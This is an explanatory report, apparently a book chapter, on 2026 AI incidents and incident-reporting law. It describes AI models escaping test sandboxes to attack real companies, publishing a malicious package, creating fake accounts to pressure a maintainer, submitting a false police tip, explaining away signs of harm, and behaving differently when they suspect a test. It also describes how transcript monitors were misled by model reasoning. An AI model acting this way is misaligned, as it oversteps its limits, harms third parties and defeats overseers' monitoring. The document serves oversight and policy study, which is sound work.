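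The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. Staff discovered the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how they then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

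| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
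| An internal research model | Entered another organisation's system after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system and read one person's private information | The model used up its text allowance |

The larger search found all four known incidents again, but this is only a small test of its recall. A search that detected only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. The staff also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search, so it may have been worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

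### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its partner Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, had supplied that environment. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew that the machines could reach the internet.

The instructions to the models contained the same mistake. A model told that it has no internet access has a reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise.

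Monitoring could have revealed the mistake, but Anthropic watched only some high-risk tests as they ran. For most, it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July search found six runs in which a model had entered a real system, about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39 per cent of all runs, and its reviewers would still have had to recognise the problem.

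Someone watching the tests live would have had plenty of time to intervene, since each of these runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful package at about its 1,400th. If an alarm had gone off at the first unexpected connection, a person could have ended the run more than a thousand actions before the package was published.

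Such an alarm would not have needed a language model to judge intentions, because a sealed test machine should connect to nothing outside except the model itself. Any other connection is a fault, so false alarms should be rare. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have checked the network logs more thoroughly.

An alarm is also useful only if someone understands what it means. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that a team at OpenAI had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May. According to OpenAI's report, nobody escalated it. OpenAI therefore had a signal about two months before its disclosure and failed at triage, while Anthropic has not reported having any signal before it started searching.

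### From a faulty setup to the models' behaviour

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

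By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind and described two faults in the models as well. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

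In one of several experiments that led to the new diagnosis, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had seen during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it explained them away once it was committed to a plan.

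The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

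Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Even the encouraging case from July looked weaker when researchers replayed the moment when the internal research model had stopped. In the replays, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If its decisions were independent, it would probably have stopped eventually, but Anthropic does not know whether they were.

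The replays began partway through a transcript, so the model may have been continuing harmful behaviour that the transcript already contained. Other Claude models graded much of the output, and staff could not check every judgement. Comparisons between versions of the same replay are more reliable than any single percentage, because a grading error would tend to affect both versions.

A separate incident at AISI makes it harder to blame the setup alone. In July, AISI tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting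 it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. A model's false belief about its surroundings cannot fully explain an attack if the model acknowledges the harm when asked.

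The diagnosis matters because it determines which control to change. If an open connection had been the whole cause, closing it would have been enough. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out. But a customer's agent may need the internet for its work, and if the model tends to explain away signs of harm, isolating test machines doesn't protect that customer.

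The experiments also suggest how well particular repairs would work. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if the model took three turns in between. A single sentence about scope at the start of a 30-hour run is therefore a weak control.

Giving the model a way to stop worked much better. The internal research model had lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. When researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Repairing the exit command takes little effort and leaves the model no reason to search elsewhere.

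### Changes to the tests

Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Before restarting, it built the classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and checked recent ones for escapes. It found no escapes from its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models work, but found several faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to damage outside.

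The company also adopted a set of rules for testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked every organisation that runs such tests to follow them. By default, a test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. The model should first look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. The tester should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.

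The tester should also state which targets and actions the exercise allows, and should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but "You do not have internet access" would then be false. A monitor given the scope should follow the run and end it at the first breach.

Anthropic then checked which of its controls would have caught the three incidents it had first reported. It says the new blocking classifier reliably catches such behaviour. The other results were mixed.

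| Control | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyberattacks in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that checks a coding agent's actions in Claude Code | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

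Anthropic can't use the filters in cybersecurity tests because the description of the exercise triggers them, so they would stop nearly everything. They still matter to the public because they suggest that a customer could not easily have made a released model do the same.

The later review would probably have missed the most serious of the three incidents. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that the activity was allowed. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. But removing the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor caught the internal research model only through what that model had written. An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alert. Anthropic is trying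 to make its monitor less easily misled by what a model writes, and meanwhile runs an extra classifier for incidents of this kind.

### Training environments and dismissed warnings

If the models' behaviour is part of the cause, their training has to be fixed too. Anthropic trains Claude partly in "environments", which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some contain faults that let a model score well by cheating, and others include tasks that a model can solve only by cheating. A model trained in either kind may learn to get round obstacles.

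Anthropic had dealt with such faults for months before the July search. In February it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer. By spring, staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. They also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

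In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them, set a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings.

Anthropic admits that some environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. A more sensitive monitor would only have given the reviewers more flags to dismiss. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for rejecting a flag. To measure how often reviewers are wrong, it could also have a second person recheck a random sample of rejected flags, much as OpenAI audited its annotators' labels.

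To test whether flawed training environments matter, researchers trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This is good evidence that such training can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the few flaws left in normal training caused the summer's incidents, because flawed environments were far more concentrated in the experiment.

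Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them in early environments meant to teach restraint, for example by rewarding a model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this training scored slightly worse on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as intended. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

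The company now calls leaving out those environments a mistake. In later experiments, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As OpenAI did with its flattering update to GPT-4o, the company acted on a strong sign that people liked the product rather than on a weak warning. A small decline can be real even when a test cannot distinguish it from chance, and repeating the test more times would have been one way to find out.

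### The contractors whose chats had no biological filters

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where paid contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors screened them inadequately.

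One setting, intended only for internal use, had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged conversations, so no reviewer could have noticed a rise in alerts. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms. A company can monitor nearly all the traffic on its list and still miss a large risk if the list is incomplete.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

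That leaves about 350 flagged red-teaming transcripts unread. If none of a random sample of 30 is harmful, then at a 95 per cent confidence level more than 30 of the 378 could still be harmful. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in these transcripts, because a person with bad intentions and a red-teamer may ask the same question. Anthropic writes that such a person could probably have been hired by a vendor, for instance in a red-teaming role. A small team could have read the remaining transcripts in a few days.

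Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. It had already learned of another failure on the same platforms through an outside tip in April. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day, but it had been open for several weeks.

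### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. It had also used link shorteners to get around its web tool's limits. The company said the effects were minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

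On 18 July, a test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip in which it claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The search of 481 million transcripts, whose results the company had published on 9 September, had not found it.

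The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The spam filter limited the damage, but nobody had intended it as a control on AI agents, and Anthropic can't count on the next recipient having one.

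Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give personal details or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms in general. A list of prohibitions covers only what its author has thought of, and this one left the model to decide which submissions were destructive. Software that lets an agent read pages but not send anything would have prevented the tip without relying on the model's judgement. Staff could then allow specific forms where a test needed them.

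Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This contains the problem, but without that access Anthropic cannot observe how a model would behave online. Its August repairs had focused on cybersecurity tests and training, while the tip came from a different kind of test in which models were meant to have internet access.

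### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built two simulations based on the incidents and ran them on eight models. In one, the model has an ordinary software task that it can't finish without breaching its sandbox. In the other, the model has a capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by leaving the permitted scope. The company counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into another organisation's system.

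| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results suggest progress, but the capture-the-flag results do not show a similar trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better there than Mythos 5, which was an outlier, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use.

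The replays of the real incidents also suggest that Mythos 5.1 has improved. It declined to take the next harmful step in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of attempts at each of three decision points. Opus 5 always declined at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, but almost never at the corresponding point in the internal research model's run, so Opus 5's improvement depends heavily on the situation.

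The results are also hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because they are better trained or because they are aware of being evaluated. Suppose a model does harm in 30 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 5 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in 20 per cent of runs, the measured rate of harm is 25 per cent. If a later model suspects a test in 80 per cent of runs, the measured rate falls to 10 per cent, although the model is just as dangerous in real use.

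Awareness can also have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks it is playing a harmless game may attack more freely than it would in reality. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and when they did conclude it, they were less likely to do serious harm. This is some evidence of better behaviour that awareness alone does not explain, but it relies on what the models wrote, and Anthropic had already once wrongly taken such statements at face value.

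Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it is in a simulation. The runs of Mythos 5 and the internal research model support this recommendation, because a model that considers attacks acceptable in simulations is dangerous if it can mistake the real internet for one.

Progress at one company also may not extend to others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with its cyber filters switched off, this OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Operators should therefore repeat the tests when they replace a model with its successor, instead of assuming the newer one is safer.

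### Criticism from Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 Democratic members of the House of Representatives signed letters in August asking the two companies to explain the incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar, who had led the effort, published a response calling Anthropic's reply "insufficient". He wrote that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year and whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

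Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's most damaging point was that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". He also objected to the company's assurance that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the incidents, because outsiders cannot test that claim without the logs.

Anthropic's assessment, published a week later, answered some of this. It disclosed the fourth incident, reported the experiments in detail and gave results for each safeguard. It also included the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can now check the claim about safeguards against one of the four incidents. Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. The results for the later review support Casar's doubts, because that monitor would probably have missed the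 Mythos 5 incident even if it had covered the test. The assessment did not report how many times internal models had acted outside their permitted environments.

METR's investigation could settle more because its agreement with Anthropic lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term is eight weeks, and the two can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers have also received the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. Casar wants Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full.

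He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs. If nobody was responsible, the companies need to assign someone to read them. If someone saw the traffic and did not report it, as happened at OpenAI, the companies need a clear rule for escalating it.

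## Incident reporting laws and learning between organisations, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic searched for incidents in its own tests only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had acted on the signal one of its teams saw in late May, and had warned others, Anthropic could have started its search about two months earlier.

Warning other organisations about AI incidents used to be voluntary. Laws passed by the European Union in 2024 and by California and New York in 2025 require some AI companies to report certain incidents to public authorities. How much other organisations can learn from these reports depends largely on which events must be reported and whether anyone changes a control afterwards.

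### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shoe shop's chatbot is not high-risk, so the shop would not have to report the chatbot's false promises.

The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online edition of the amended law, requires each provider to run a monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must study how the system interacts with other AI systems. It must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Neither the article nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets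 a minimum for recall or coverage.

The European Commission's *Article 73* covers the reporting of serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people in several member states.

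Suppose a hiring tool starts rejecting applicants over 50 in one country, and its provider finds out on 1 March 2028. If this breaks EU law on age discrimination, the provider must report it by 16 March, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

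The example is set in 2028 because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter, still formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the two articles could bind before the postponed dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives those dates for incident reporting.

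Many older systems may remain exempt even after those dates. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a monitoring plan until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2030. This gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning ageing systems, as FDA reviews once did for makers of medical devices.

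### Rules for the most advanced models

The EU did not postpone its duties on general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could start enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

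One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. In the first report, a company describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause and any safeguards that failed. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news, social media and incident databases, which should help them find harms that their own monitoring cannot detect.

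Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. METR notes that the law also makes a developer's published safety framework binding, with fines of up to a million dollars for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition but allows only 72 hours for reporting.

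| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most advanced models | No undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | In force and enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
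| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

### Whether near misses count

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. Under the code of practice, companies are asked for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident to which the near misses may be connected. A company that has had only near misses therefore has nothing to report.

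California's definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require harm: death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model; and harm from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 reserves that term for dangers such as an AI-assisted biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

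The fourth kind of incident can be a near miss. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. New York's legislators first passed a version that tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and later adopted California's wording.

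These definitions leave out some events that other companies would want to know about. For almost a year, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic found no clear misuse, so the gap would probably not count as an incident under any of these laws. Other developers could have the same kind of gap, and an early warning would let them check.

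### The 2026 test incidents under these laws

Article 73 would not have covered the cybersecurity test incidents even without the postponement, because the models were not high-risk systems under the Act. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is more relevant. Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company, Mythos 5 published a harmful package that 15 real systems installed, and OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. All three fit the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July, so a report under the code would have been due by Wednesday 29 July.

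A company could dispute this because the code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. On that view, a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. Taking personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights if EU law protected the people concerned, but briefly entering a system and taking nothing might not. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a provider puts a model on the EU market. This exemption could cover the runs by Anthropic's internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, although signatories to the code agree to track incidents during development too.

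Probably none of these incidents was reportable under California's law. They caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to catastrophic damage, so only the clause on deception could apply, and it covers only deception of the model's developer. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned badly and recklessly, not that they had tried to deceive the company. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not its developer, by creating fake accounts. OpenAI's models got past a control when they left their sealed environment, but that alone is not deception. New York's law would give the same results.

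The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Even if ChatGPT contributed to the eight killings, they fall below California's threshold for a catastrophe and did not result from a loss of control.

The deadlines in all these laws depend on when a company learns of an incident or its own part in it. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and the company discovered it in August, so a five-day deadline would not have shortened the seven months in between. If two companies each have 50 reportable incidents a year, and one detects 40 while the other detects 10, the company with better monitoring files four times as many reports and looks more dangerous. The Commission's reporting form for general-purpose models partly addresses this by including both the start date and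 the date of detection, so an authority can calculate the delay. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form does not define these dates. An incident's "end" could be when the company repaired the system or when people stopped suffering harm.

### Compulsory, voluntary and mixed reporting

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that companies have good reasons to keep their failures private, as practitioners told NIST. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look minor individually can be serious in total. The shoe shop's thirty clerks similarly missed a common cause because each settled only one refund.

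Opponents object that reporting creates work for companies and for the authorities that must read the reports. The amount of work depends largely on who has to report. The code's drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If each of 15 companies sent 200 near misses a month, about the number of moderate alerts that OpenAI's agent monitor raised, an authority would get 3,000 reports a month. At half an hour each, ten full-time employees could read them. This seems manageable, since the drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. If 100,000 businesses using chatbots each sent one report a month, the authority would need more than 300 readers, and most of the reports would concern matters like wrong refund terms.

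Liability is a harder problem, because a victim's lawyers can use the facts in a report even though the code describes it as "not an admission of wrongdoing". British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about an account that the company's own monitoring had flagged. Such cases may lead companies to record less or phrase their findings vaguely. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which should encourage candour. But the exemption also keeps the details from other developers, who will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

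Voluntary reporting avoids much of this fear and can cover events that no legislator has thought of, but its record in AI is poor. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database has invited developers and operators to explain what went wrong, and by March 2025 only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had any response attached. Careful companies may also be the most willing to report, so the worst failures may be the least likely to appear.

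Dixon and Frase, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, argue for a hybrid system in which companies must report every incident and near miss, while researchers, journalists and the public can report voluntarily. A hybrid seems the best of the three approaches, but the compulsory part should probably be narrower and start with serious incidents. Authorities can penalise a company for hiding a death, but they can't easily prove that it noticed a near miss. Companies could also be required to report when a critical control fails for longer than a set time, even if there is no known harm. Such a failure is easier to define than a near miss, and the rule would have covered Anthropic's missing filters.

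### How regulators correct driverless cars

Driverless cars already have a mixed system of this kind. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put them in hospital, and lets them report minor ones monthly. If a company decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must also file a recall. This often means installing new software, which may not require taking the cars to a workshop.

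In December 2023, two driverless cars from Waymo, a large US taxi service, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, which also meant that one correction could fix the entire fleet. Waymo updated all its cars by mid-January and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February.

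A recall doesn't guarantee that the repair works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass stopped school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district's evidence came from cameras on its own buses, so it could check the fix without relying on Waymo.

Regulators can also restrict where a fleet drives. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so California acted on near misses at most. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that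 year, but still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The restriction removed the dangerous situation without closing the service. By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Outsiders can compare the number of crashes with the federal reports, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage, and the human figure requires assumptions about how many minor crashes drivers never report. The overall average is also a poor guide to rare situations such as freeway closures, where the cars can still need a correction even if they are safer than human drivers on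 the whole.

Nobody can yet calculate a comparable public incident rate for chatbots or agents, because authorities do not collect figures on use alongside incidents. In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should combine the two. Without usage figures, a rise in reported incidents could mean that a model has become more dangerous or that more people are using it.

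Crash reporting for self-driving cars also depends on companies being honest. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, and the company later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Concealing a crash on a public street is risky because it usually leaves witnesses and damage, whereas a failure inside an AI company's test environment may leave only logs that the company controls.

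### Whether recorded incidents lead to change

Researchers have tried to find out what happens after AI incidents by studying the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build mainly from news reports. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records, kept incidents from 2020 onwards, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other cases less relevant to monitoring, which left 480. They then used a program to search the news reports and other data for signs that organisations had done what nine provisions of the AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data-protection law describe.

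In 57.5 per cent of incidents, the program found evidence that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system. This suggests that publicity often has consequences, though usually after the harm. But the program relied on words such as "recall" and "shutdown", and Mumtaz and colleagues did not check its results against experts' judgements. If it detected 90 per cent of real withdrawals but wrongly counted 30 per cent of the other incidents, the true share would be about 46 per cent. A withdrawal also does not show that the company found the cause, or that the system was safer when it came back.

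The same study found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 in 77.1 per cent of incidents, and it classed those incidents as non-compliant. That label is misleading, because Article 72 did not yet bind anyone and many of the incidents happened outside the EU. A journalist may also have no reason to mention a company's monitoring system.

The organisations' own monitoring found only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought the other 456, or 95 per cent, to light. The study's researchers classed 87.5 per cent of the 24 as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. They take this as a sign that internal monitoring may greatly improve compliance, but warn that well-run organisations may simply be the ones that both monitor and comply. A more basic problem is that the program judged compliance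 with Article 72 partly by how an incident came to light. Incidents that companies detected themselves were therefore already more likely to count as compliant, which may explain much of the gap.

The 95 per cent figure also depends on which failures reach the news. Suppose newspapers cover half of the failures that outsiders discover, but only 1 per cent of those that companies find and fix themselves. The 456 external cases would then represent 912 real ones, and the 24 internal cases would represent 2,400. Companies would be finding almost three quarters of all failures, although they found only one in twenty of those in the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a company's internal records can differ greatly from the database, as Microsoft's do, where monitors reported most incidents.

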